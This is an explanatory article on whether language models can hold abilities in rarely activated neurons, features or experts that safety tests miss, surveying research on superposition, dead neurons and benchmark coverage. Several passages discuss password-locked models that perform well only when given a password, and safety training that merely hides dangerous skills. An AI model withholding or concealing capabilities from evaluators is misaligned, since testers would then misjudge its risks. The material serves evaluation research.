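# Hidden capabilities in rarely activated parts of neural networks

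## What it would mean for an ability to sit in a little-used part of a network

A hidden capability is something a trained machine learning model can do that its testers have not found. The subject mostly concerns large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because developers decide whether to release them partly on the results of tests for dangerous skills. A model uses only some of its parts on any one input, and a test covers only a small sample of inputs, so an ability might sit in parts that the test never activates. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what counts as a part of a network and what counts as using it.

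### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results to produce a new list. Training adjusts the weights little by little over a huge body of text until the network predicts the next token well. The weights then stay fixed, and everything the network can do without outside help comes from them.

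A neuron is one position in such a layer. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a simple function, and the result is the neuron's activation on that token. The sum is large only when the input contains the pattern that the weights match, so different inputs activate different neurons. In older networks, the function turned every negative sum into exactly zero, so a neuron was "off" when its activation was zero. Most current language models use smoother functions whose output is often near zero but not exactly zero, so counting active neurons requires choosing a threshold.

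Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, chose their cutoff based on the model's performance. For each token, they kept the largest activations, set the rest to zero, and looked for the highest share of zeros at which the model still kept 99% of its score. In LLaDA-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, that share was around 80% on a set of coding problems. It tended to rise with model size and varied from task to task. The neurons that matter also change with the input, so a neuron that can be dropped for one token may be needed for the next.

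*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) uses another definition, under which a neuron is activated on an input if removing it changes the model's resulting internal representation by more than a set amount. The two definitions can give different results, since a neuron may take a large value that later layers cancel out.

Neurons are also awkward to count because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in an image-recognition network that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They propose the feature as a better unit. A feature is a direction in the network's activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, that represents one recognisable thing. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, where a positive weight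 excites the next feature and a negative one inhibits it. In the same network, one can trace how features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue combine into one for a dog's head. Language models are harder to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an attempt to explain the neurons of the early model GPT-2 one at a time, which produced good explanations for more than 1,000 neurons but failed for the vast majority.

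The leading explanation for why each neuron takes part in many features is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present on most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored more of them, but this caused interference, where one active feature makes others look slightly active.

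Rare features are the easiest for a network to store on top of one another, because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. Two independent features that each occur on half of all inputs will occur together on a quarter of them, but if each occurs on one input in a thousand, they will occur together on only one in a million. Now suppose a neuron takes part in 100 unrelated features, each present on one token in a thousand. The neuron fires on nearly 10% of tokens, even though each feature is rare. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their toy result carries over to real networks, but if it does, a rare ability need not depend on neurons that rarely fire.

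To identify the features themselves, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that represents a model's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. They can then count how often each feature is active, as they would for neurons. The dictionary is an approximation, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for the right units as unfinished.

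A mixture-of-experts model is divided into parts by design. Most of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026, has 896 experts per layer and selects 16 for each token, so it uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights per token, a little under 4%.

### When a model has an ability that it does not show

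Nobody has a rigorous account of what it means for a model to have a capability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives an informal one that is a useful starting point. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, one that does not itself supply the ability. For translating single French words into English, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French-English dictionary is not.

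On this account, a capability is hidden from anyone who does not know which prompt brings it out, so the same capability can be hidden from an outside auditor but known to the developer. The account also makes it very hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may always be a prompt that nobody has tried.

Greenblatt and colleagues exclude fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen task, from their definition of possessing a capability. That definition suits a model that outsiders can only prompt, but it suits a downloadable model less well, since anyone who has the weights can train them further. The broader term "latent capability" covers any capability that is present in the weights but does not show under the test conditions used. Elicitation is any procedure meant to make it show, whether by prompting, changing the activations directly (steering) or a small amount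 of fine-tuning.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws the line differently. It counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. An ability that appears only after training on ten examples would be absent by this definition but possibly latent by the other. The disagreement is partly about words, but such cases are also where it is hardest to tell whether training revealed an ability or taught it.

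Having a capability is also a matter of degree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines it by the probability that a model solves a task within a computing budget, with one threshold for practical impossibility and a much higher one for reliable success. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will almost certainly fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts.

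It can be quite ordinary for a model to have an ability it doesn't show. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), researchers asked three models outright for content that breaks normal cause and effect and got it in 80 to 87% of cases; the paper compares this with what the models write under standard prompts. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to label queries by the capabilities needed to answer them, along three axes. Given four worked examples, the model got all three labels right 68.04% of the time, while simple classifiers reading its internal activations did so 94.02% of the time. Researchers trained the classifiers on the labelling task, so the model may not be able to use the information they extracted. Still, the activations contained information that did not reach the answer, and nothing in the result suggests that it was in a little-used part of the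 network.

### Four meanings of "rarely activated"

People who speak of little-used parts may have any of four measurements in mind.

| Part | What one measures | Little used means |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron or feature | Firing rate: the share of tokens in a stated text sample on which it is active | A low firing rate |
| Weight | Its size, ignoring the sign | Close to zero |
| Expert | The share of tokens that the router sends to it | Well below an even split |
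| Circuit | How often an input contains the combination that sets it off | A rare combination |

A weight's size does not show how much the network uses it. Suppose a neuron adds up two inputs, one with the value 100 on every token and a weight of 0.02, the other with the value 1 and a weight of 0.5. The small weight contributes 2 to the sum and the large one only 0.5, so deleting the small weight changes the sum four times as much, on every token. These numbers are made up but plausible. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* that large language models contain a few internal values about 100 times bigger than the typical one. They therefore judge a weight by its size multiplied by the overall magnitude of the input it acts on. Conversely, a large weight attached to a neuron that fires on one token in a million is almost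 never used.

Whether an expert is little-used should be judged against how often it would be active if the router spread work evenly. In Kimi K3, an even spread would still leave each expert inactive on 98% of tokens. A frequently used expert can also contain neurons that rarely matter. Szatkowski and colleagues found that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, part of each expert goes unused even when the router selects it.

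A circuit can rarely fire even though its inputs are common. Olah and colleagues describe circuits that compute a logical AND, firing only when two features are present together. If each feature appears independently on 1% of tokens, both appear together on one token in 10,000. The circuit's output is a rare feature, but superposition may spread it over neurons that also fire for other features, in which case a survey of neuron firing rates would miss it.

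Being small is also different from being little used, because a tiny part of a network can be in heavy use. According to *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), switching off three neurons out of more than 1.1 billion made a model with 72 billion weights collapse completely, on ordinary text as well as on benchmarks.

All of these measurements except the size of a weight depend on the text used. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that certain neurons detect curves, but could not rule out that some other, rare kind of image also activates them. A firing rate of zero shows only that nothing in the sample triggered the unit.

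### Two claims and two rivals

The idea that abilities are hidden in little-used parts of a network combines two claims. The localisation claim is that some abilities sit in such parts, so removing those parts would remove the abilities and leave the rest of the model mostly intact. The coverage claim is that standard tests never activate those parts. Either claim can be true without the other. A model might keep its Welsh grammar in neurons that fire only on Welsh, but a multilingual benchmark would still activate them. Or the ability to read chess notation might depend on the busiest neurons in the network and go unnoticed because no test question required it.

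For an ability to be localised, there must be a set of units specific to it, but those units need not be next to each other. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) reports that neurons with an outsized influence on rare tokens are scattered through the network, even though they act in a coordinated way.

An unexpected ability has two other possible explanations. One is suppression, in which the ability sits in frequently used parts of the network but something else in the network keeps it out of the answer. Greenblatt and colleagues point to growing evidence that training meant to remove dangerous skills often only hides them, since specially written prompts can bring them back. The other is that the network may have learned the ability during the test, if it appeared only after fine-tuning or after a prompt full of worked solutions.

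The three explanations predict different things. If the ability sits in a little-used part, the right input should be enough to bring it out, with no training or clever prompt, because nothing is suppressing it. That input should also activate units that stay inactive throughout the benchmark. Setting those units to zero should destroy the ability without changing the benchmark scores, while zeroing an equal number of other inactive units should affect neither.

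If an ability is suppressed, the relevant information should already be in the busy activations while the model is still failing. A slight intervention should then restore much of the ability, including on kinds of problems that the intervention didn't cover. Greenblatt and colleagues saw roughly this in models they had trained to perform well only when given a password. One demonstration was often enough to restore much of the performance.

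If the procedure is instead teaching the model a new ability, performance should improve with the number of examples, and the gains should mostly be limited to similar problems. The most telling comparison is with a similar model known to lack the ability. If the same procedure improves that model just as much, there is no reason to think it revealed a hidden ability in the first.

Deleting a rarely active circuit by zeroing it abolishes the behaviour whether the circuit holds the skill or only switches on a skill held in busier parts of the network, as a password detector would. Retraining the model afterwards can help tell these cases apart. If a handful of training examples restores the ability, but does less for a model that never had it, the deleted units were probably only the switch.

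## Neurons and features that rarely fire

If a benchmark misses an ability because it is in a little-used part of the network, the obvious place to look is among neurons that stay inactive throughout the benchmark. Such neurons exist, and in some layers of some older models they are the majority. Showing that they do anything is harder, and there is a theoretical reason to think that a network can have a rarely used skill without relying on neurons that rarely fire.

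### When a neuron counts as inactive

ReLU, a function common in older models, turns every negative sum into zero. A neuron's sum also includes a constant, the bias, which training adjusts along with the weights. If the bias is strongly negative, only an input that closely matches the neuron's weights can bring the sum above zero, so the neuron can output exactly zero on almost all text. When it outputs zero, it contributes nothing to the next layer.

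The smoother functions in most newer models, such as GELU and SiLU, rarely output exactly zero. GELU turns a sum of −3 into about −0.004 and a sum of −0.5 into about −0.15. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) therefore counted a neuron in such a model as dead if its activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 across the whole dataset. An output of −0.004 is within that range and −0.15 is outside it, although ReLU would have output zero for both sums.

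How often a neuron appears to fire can depend heavily on the activation threshold. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small whose activation exceeds 0.1 on 70.9% of tokens but exceeds 1.0 on only 11.3%, so it looks frequently active at the lower threshold and fairly specialised at the higher one. Its activations form two groups, a large one centred near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5.

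### Dead neurons in the OPT models

The best-known count of neurons that never fire comes from Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They ran OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion weights, on more than 20 million tokens of text and recorded which neurons fired at least once. The text included Wikipedia articles, computer code, mathematics, Reddit comments and medical abstracts. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired.

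The dead neurons were in the first half of the network, while the second half was fully active. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly handle words and short phrases, which are limited enough in number that a wide layer can have a separate neuron for many of them. Later layers handle finer distinctions of meaning, which are far too numerous for each to have its own neuron.

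In the 66-billion-weight model, 5,351 of the neurons that did fire responded to between one and five tokens each, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" or "school". If the dead neurons in the same layers are similar, they probably detect rarer words, which would not worry a tester looking for hidden capabilities.

The 350-million-weight model had no dead neurons. It normalises after each block of calculations, whereas the other models normalise before, so the number of dead neurons may depend on small design choices as well as on the text.

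A neuron with a low firing rate can also be active in many texts. Voita and colleagues noticed some neurons that fired only at the first few positions of a passage. A neuron that fired only at the first three positions of every 2,048-token passage would be active on 0.15% of tokens but in 100% of passages.

### Never, or not yet

Voita and colleagues suggest that the dead neurons may be unable to fire on any text, or may respond to patterns so rare that the sample contained none. Only the second explanation allows for hidden abilities, and 20 million tokens are too few to rule it out. OPT's training data contained about 180 billion tokens. A neuron that fires on one token in ten million would have fired about 18,000 times on that much text, which might be enough to learn something, but it would have about a 14% chance of never firing in a random sample of 20 million. A real sample is even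 less informative because it may leave out whole subjects or languages.

Several checks could separate the two readings:

- **Inspect the weights.** Where a normalisation step comes first, it limits the size of the numbers entering a layer, so one can calculate the largest sum that a neuron could possibly reach. If that is negative, the neuron can never fire. If it is positive, the question stays open, since there may be no text that produces the required input.
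- **Run more text**, ideally the training data itself, and see which of the silent neurons wake up.
- **Search for an input** that activates a chosen neuron, by adjusting the text step by step to raise the neuron's sum.

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders already do something like the second check for features. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a feature as dead if it stays at or near zero over 10,000 training steps, or between 10 and 50 million tokens, and then measures how many dead features recover in the next such window. According to the paper, counting over a single batch is unreliable because it often marks rare features as dead. However, a dead feature is a fault in the autoencoder's dictionary and does not necessarily correspond to anything unused in the model itself.

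Even if a silent neuron fired, that would show only that it responds to something. To show that it supports an ability, researchers would still have to delete it and test what the model can no longer do.

### Inactive on one question, active on the next

A neuron that is inactive on one input may be active on others. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model, the same factual questions in ten languages. They called a neuron non-activated on a question if its value at the last token was zero or below in all ten languages. Such neurons were common on any one question, but fewer than 10% of them stayed inactive across the whole test set. When they looked at every token of a question instead of only the last, fewer than 0.8% were inactive throughout.

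BLOOMZ uses GELU, whose output is negative exactly when the sum is negative, so this test is close to the one for ReLU. But the result doesn't contradict the OPT count, because Voita and colleagues reported the worst layers of a much larger model, whereas Wang and colleagues started from neurons that were inactive on one question. Wang and colleagues found that a neuron that looks unused on one question is usually active on another, which is why they urge caution about pruning.

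More recent models seem to have far fewer dead neurons. Singh and Sajjad tested several models on five datasets, covering reading comprehension, toxic comments, everyday physics, sentence completion and film reviews. They found the following shares of dead neurons in the first, middle and last blocks of each model.

| Model | First block | Middle block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
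| Phi-2 | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Phi-2 uses GELU, so ReLU alone can't explain the high figures. The three models with the lowest figures use SiLU, but they differ from the others in many other ways too. The main gap in this evidence is that Singh and Sajjad skipped the blocks between the first and the middle, where Voita and colleagues found many dead neurons in OPT. Still, any ability hidden in the Qwen2.5 blocks that Singh and Sajjad examined would have to be in neurons that fire at least occasionally on quite ordinary text.

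Some training methods increase the number of inactive neurons. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty on activations so that models run faster. At the recommended strength, more than 30% of neurons stay at zero for a whole training step of just over a million tokens. One step is too short to show that a neuron never fires, since a neuron that fires on one token in ten million would be silent in about 90% of such steps.

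### Dormant neurons and the ability to learn

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, have their own measure of how inactive a neuron is, called the dormancy score. It is usually the average size of the neuron's activation, ignoring the sign, divided by the average for all neurons in the same layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen cutoff. For example, if the layer's average is 1, a neuron that averages 0.02 has a score of 0.02 and is dormant at a cutoff of 0.025.

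Because the score is an average, it can't distinguish a dead neuron from one that fires strongly but rarely. In the same layer, a neuron with an activation of 10 on one token in 100,000 and zero on the rest would score 0.0001. A neuron's highest recorded activation is more useful for finding rare abilities.

In *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, He and Liu (2025) trained a system that chooses the picture quality for streamed video and switched its connection between high and low bandwidth. A growing share of its neurons fell to zero output, and most never recovered. But they argue that zero output alone doesn't show that a neuron has stopped learning, because it may still receive a gradient, the quantity that determines how training changes each weight. They call a neuron silent only if its output and gradient are both zero.

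Whether an inactive neuron can learn again depends on its activation function. Zhang and Sui (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Network's Behavior from Neuron Activation Perspective*, note that a ReLU neuron receives a gradient only when it is active. One that is off on every input therefore can't recover by updating its own weights, although changes in earlier layers may reactivate it. A GELU neuron also outputs zero when its weighted inputs sum to zero, but its slope there is one half, so its incoming weights can still change. A nearly inactive GELU neuron may be spare capacity that further training can use, and any skill it gains that way is newly learned.

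Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, used activations and gradients to look for dead neurons in recent models trained with Muon, a popular method for turning gradients into weight changes. They found that a neuron with a small gradient tends to receive small updates under Muon, which can keep it from ever becoming useful. In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion weights, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons (roughly 1%) had both very weak activations and very weak gradients, and these were concentrated in the early layers. In Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model, about 28% of the neurons in the first layer, which has no experts, were very weak on both measures.

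The most informative result is that 99.8% of the neurons in Rnj-1 that were dead on web text were also dead on a second web collection, on code and on mathematics. A neuron reserved for code should have fired on code. Dewulf and colleagues conclude that these neurons contribute little, though they describe the analysis of existing models as preliminary. In their own training runs, a change to Muon that prevented neuron death also produced better models. This fits the view that dead neurons are unused capacity, although the change affected other neurons too.

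This is fairly good evidence that Rnj-1's dead neurons don't store specialised skills as broad as programming, but it is weaker evidence against very rare skills. The activation measure was again a kind of average, so it might have missed a brief burst on one token in a million. A neuron for an obscure subject missing from all four datasets would also have looked dead.

### How a rare skill can do without a rare neuron

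Under superposition, a rare skill may have no neurons of its own. It can instead depend on a rarely active direction across neurons that often fire for other reasons. A search for silent neurons can miss such a skill.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours stored in two dimensions, which one can treat as two neurons. Suppose the colours are red, green and blue, and the network represents them as three directions at equal angles:

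| Colour present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer checks for a colour by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in that colour's row, adding the two results and replacing a negative total with zero. If only blue is present, the total for blue is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, while the totals for red and green are both −0.5 and become zero, so the network recovers blue perfectly. Recovery is less accurate when colours occur together. If red and blue are both present, the total for each is only 0.5, and if all three are present, they cancel out and every total is zero.

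Suppose red and green each appear independently on 5% of tokens and blue on one in a million. If a neuron counts as active whenever its value is outside −0.1 to 0.1, neuron 1 is active on nearly 10% of tokens and neuron 2 on about 5%. Someone who measured only these firing rates would see two frequently active neurons and no sign of the rare feature, blue.

Deleting neurons wouldn't isolate blue either. Without neuron 1, red disappears, but blue still reads as 0.75. Without neuron 2, red is unharmed, but green and blue give identical readings, so the next layer can't tell them apart. Deleting blue's direction removes blue, but also weakens red and green to 0.75. So the localisation claim holds for red, a common colour, because deleting neuron 1 removes it and leaves green and blue mostly intact. The claim fails for blue, the rare colour, because no set of neurons can be deleted that would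 remove blue and leave red and green mostly intact.

Rare features are the easiest to store in superposition because they seldom occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that important features tend to get cleaner directions of their own, while packing unimportant ones together does less harm. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can compute absolute values while its features are in superposition, so shared neurons can perform simple calculations as well as store features.

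There is less evidence from language models, but Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) come close to a test in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They added an invented task to the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. The task used 100 tokens with a secret order, and the model had to compare two of them. In the rarest version, one example appeared in every ten batches of training data. Larger models learned much rarer versions than small ones did, and they also correctly compared pairs they hadn't seen.

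Huang and colleagues then looked inside the trained models and found the secret order along a single direction in the list of numbers that the first layer passes to the next. The superposition argument predicts this result, but the evidence isn't conclusive. A few dedicated neurons could have produced that direction, and the researchers didn't measure how often the neurons involved fired on other text.

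However, *Distributed Specialization* provides some evidence of a link between token rarity and individual neurons. In the last layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models, it identifies about 1% of neurons as having an unusually large effect on predictions of rare tokens, and it finds no comparable group for common ones. But the paper measures the neurons' influence, not how often they fire, and it leaves out the very rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently.

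### Selectivity in larger models

A larger model has more neurons, so it might represent each rare feature with its own neuron instead of in superposition. That would make hidden abilities easier to locate as models grow.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested a version of this in models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion weights. They ran the same 10 million or so tokens through pairs of separately trained models and looked for neurons that were each other's closest match by correlation, which they call Rosetta Neurons. A neuron devoted to one feature should have a match in another model, but a neuron that mixes many features probably won't, because each model mixes them differently.

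The number of matched neurons grew with model size, as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has only three to five times as many matched ones, so they make up a smaller share of the total. As models grew, the matched neurons also became more selective and responded increasingly to code and mathematics, while the other neurons stayed unselective.

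Some matched neurons are very precise. Dravid and colleagues used a single neuron from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages, and it scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than random selection at 0.06. Specialised neurons do exist, but any test that included JavaScript would activate this one.

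Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth with a model of how a network divides its limited capacity among features. They rank features by importance, which depends partly on how common a feature is, and assume that importance falls as a power of rank. Making a feature cleaner brings less and less benefit, so the best allocation gives clean neurons to the top features, up to some cutoff rank, and leaves the rest in superposition. If importance falls with the square of rank, a network with 100 times as many neurons has a cutoff only ten times further down the list.

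On this account, larger models have dedicated neurons for rarer features, but at any model size many still rarer features have no neuron of their own. Usefulness can partly make up for rarity. In a simplified model by Huang and colleagues, a network keeps the features with the highest product of frequency and usefulness, so it can keep a rare feature that reduces errors enough when it appears.

The theory fits the measured growth, but the matching method is least reliable for the rarest neurons. A neuron that fires on one token in a million would fire only about ten times in the sample, too few to estimate a correlation reliably. It is still unknown whether the largest models also contain neurons for features that rare.

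## How much of a network a benchmark exercises

Researchers can measure whether standard tests leave parts of a network inactive. Software engineers have long used a similar measure called code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during testing. Tests can't reveal bugs in lines that never run, so low coverage is a warning, but full coverage doesn't prove that the program is correct.

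### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, adapted the idea to neural networks. Code coverage itself says little about a network, because almost every input runs the same code with different numbers. When they gave 15 networks ten random inputs each, all of the code ran every time. They therefore counted neurons instead. For a set of test inputs and a threshold *t*:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds *t* on at least one input) ÷ (number of neurons in the network)

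If a picture of a red car activates five neurons in a network of eight, the picture's coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. Adding more pictures can raise coverage but never lower it.

On the same ten inputs that ran all the code, neuron coverage (the share of neurons activated above a threshold, here 0.75) ranged from 0.3% in a large image classifier to 33.1% in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. A complete standard test set of 10,000 digits covered 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three such digit-recognition networks. The full test set therefore left at least 16% of the neurons in each network below the threshold, though those neurons may still contribute to the output.

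Pei and colleagues could activate most of the remaining neurons with a program that searches for inputs that activate chosen neurons. Starting from at most 35 inputs per network, the program activated every neuron it targeted within about three minutes. The researchers left out some layers of the image networks because a few neurons there were very hard to activate.

Later researchers defined measures of how thoroughly a test exercises each neuron, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) collects several of them. One divides the range of values that a neuron took on the training data into sections and counts how many the test reaches. Another counts the neurons that the test pushes outside that range. These stricter measures are useful because a neuron may have a different effect when its value is 8 than when it is 0.3.

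Language models need their own coverage measures, since they generate an answer one token at a time and each neuron takes a new value at every step. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes three and applies them to Llama 2 7B, using sets of 1,000 prompts derived from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong. The lower figure in each row is for prompts based on one category of question, and the higher is for prompts based on all categories.

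| A neuron counts as covered if | Coverage |
|---|---|
| It exceeds a threshold at any step of any answer | 90.8% to 99.6% |
| It exceeds the threshold more than a set number of times in one answer | 70.1% to 77.6% |
| It is among the most active few in its layer at any step | 18.8% to 32.1% |

The broadest set of prompts left 0.4% of the neurons uncovered under one definition of coverage and 68% under another. A claim that a benchmark exercises only a third of a network therefore means little without the definition used.

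### Whether higher coverage exposes more faults

Engineers care about code coverage because tests that run more of the code should find more bugs. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is also true of language models with 12 million to 7 billion weights. They made small changes to the spelling or wording of 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly, creating one batch that the model then got wrong and another, with similar changes, that it still got right.

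Adding the error-causing texts raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than adding the harmless ones, averaged over all models and criteria. The difference should be much larger if coverage tracks faults. Most of the increase came from adding new text, whether or not it caused errors. The largest gap was in the kind of model behind chatbots, where neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose by 4.1 points with the error-causing texts and 1.9 points with the harmless ones.

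Coverage was somewhat more useful for guiding a search. Ren and colleagues repeatedly altered texts at random, kept the ones that raised coverage and altered those further. Of 10,000 texts generated without guidance, 15.89% caused errors. Guidance from plain neuron coverage raised this to 16.04%, and a combination of three criteria raised it to 20.45%.

Xie and colleagues report a bigger benefit. On Llama 2 7B, their coverage-guided searches produced a faulty answer 76% of the time on average, compared with 57% for other methods. The two results are hard to compare because Xie and colleagues looked for false or toxic answers, while Ren and colleagues looked for small edits that change the model's output. Xie and colleagues also checked every neuron's activity at every step, whereas Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text. Like the dormancy score,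 such an average can hide a neuron that fires strongly but rarely.

Doubts about the usefulness of coverage go back at least to *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). None of these studies looked for unexpected skills, and finding a misread sentence is different from finding an unknown ability. But the results of Ren and colleagues suggest that when a new test activates new neurons, the most likely reason is that the text is unfamiliar.

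### How much text it takes to activate a rare unit

If a unit (a neuron or feature) fires on a share *p* of tokens, the chance that it never fires in a test of *n* independently drawn tokens is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small.

GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, has 1,319 test questions. At 150 tokens per question and answer, that would be about 200,000 tokens. If the tokens were independent, a unit that fires on one token in a million would have a probability of e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, of never firing during the test. If a network had 1,000 such units, the test would activate only about 180 of them. Reducing a unit's probability of never firing to 5% would take about 3 million tokens, or 15 benchmarks of that size. A unit that fires a tenth as often would require 30 million tokens.

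These figures are optimistic because real tokens aren't independent. They come in documents, and a document stays on its topic. Imagine a unit that responds to heraldry. One document in 10,000 is about heraldry, and the unit fires on 1% of the tokens in those documents and nowhere else. Its overall firing rate is still one in a million, but its chance of staying silent is higher:

| How the tokens are grouped | Silent through 200,000 tokens | Silent through 3 million tokens |
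|---|---|---|
| Independent tokens | 82% | 5% |
| Questions of 150 tokens | 90% | 21% |
| Passages of 2,000 tokens | 99% | 86% |

Once a passage on heraldry has activated the unit, further firing in the same passage doesn't increase the number of units the benchmark has exercised. When passages are long, coverage therefore depends on the number of separate passages, and 200,000 tokens make only 100 passages of 2,000 tokens each.

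Even this table assumes that the test is a random sample of all text, which no benchmark is. An arithmetic benchmark may contain no heraldry, in which case the unit will not activate however many problems are added. On the other hand, 300 tokens about heraldry would activate the unit with a probability of 95%, the same as 3 million tokens drawn independently from all text. A tester who knows what to look for therefore needs very little text, but this doesn't help with abilities that nobody has thought of.

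Experiments also show that inputs from the same category activate fewer distinct neurons than inputs from different categories. In a digit-reading network with 268 neurons, Pei and colleagues found that an image activates about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit share 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits share 46. In BERT, an older language model, Ren and colleagues found that 2,500 texts from one category covered 59.0% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75. Adding 2,500 more texts from the same category raised coverage to 67.5%, while adding 2,500 from a different category instead raised it to 83.0%.

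Near-duplicate texts add even less coverage. Ren and colleagues built a set of 5,000 texts by lightly editing a small number of originals, and it covered 65.7% of BERT's neurons, compared with 83.0% for 5,000 separate texts. A benchmark made by filling different names and numbers into a few templates probably has the same weakness.

### Counting experts and counting neurons

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how many experts a benchmark uses in a mixture-of-experts model, and how many neurons within them. For every token of an answer, they estimated how strongly each neuron pushed the model towards that token, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons in each layer. They then counted the distinct neurons selected across all the questions and divided by the total number in the model. An expert counted as used if any of its neurons was selected on any question.

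The two measures were tested on samples from up to three domains: mathematics and reasoning, coding, and general knowledge. Both rose as the data became more diverse, but the share of experts used was typically above 90% already, which left little room to distinguish datasets. The neuron measure was more sensitive, and was about the same for 600 samples from three domains as for 900 samples from one. The pattern held for both long and short samples, so it wasn't just because longer answers give neurons more chances to activate.

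If Kimi K3's router chose its 16 of 896 experts evenly and independently for each token, fewer than 1% of the experts in a layer would still be unused after 300 tokens. Real routers choose less evenly, but they still need little text to use almost every expert at least once. A benchmark can therefore activate every expert while many neurons inside those experts stay inactive.

The neuron figures count only the neurons that contribute most strongly, not all those that fire. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the figure for the model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.9%, but neurons in the other 95% may also have been active.

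To check that the selected neurons matter, Ying and colleagues deleted the ones they had identified on GSM8K. Performance fell much more sharply than when they deleted random neurons, but the same deletion had little effect on ARC, a benchmark of science questions. Testing on a single benchmark can therefore miss most of the harm from deleting neurons that matter for another. Deleting the neurons identified on ARC, however, hurt performance on both benchmarks.

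Ying and colleagues also found that newer models in the same family tended to score higher while relying on fewer of these key neurons. They suggest that the newer models generalise better and so can do more with fewer neurons. Another possibility is that the growing share of other neurons leaves room for hidden abilities. The measurements don't rule out either explanation, because they cover only the neurons that the chosen benchmarks used.

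### Finding the concepts that benchmarks miss

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, first posted in December 2025, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) count the features of a sparse autoencoder, which they call concepts, instead of neurons. Most neurons have no clear meaning, so even a precise count of inactive ones doesn't tell a tester what to test next. Each feature comes with a short description, so a tester can identify what a benchmark misses.

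Their method, Competency Gaps, works as follows. They run each benchmark question through the model, and the autoencoder gives a value for every concept on every token. They average each concept's values over the tokens in the question, so that long questions don't dominate. Then they add up these averages over all questions in the benchmark to get a total for each concept, and compare it with the benchmark's average:

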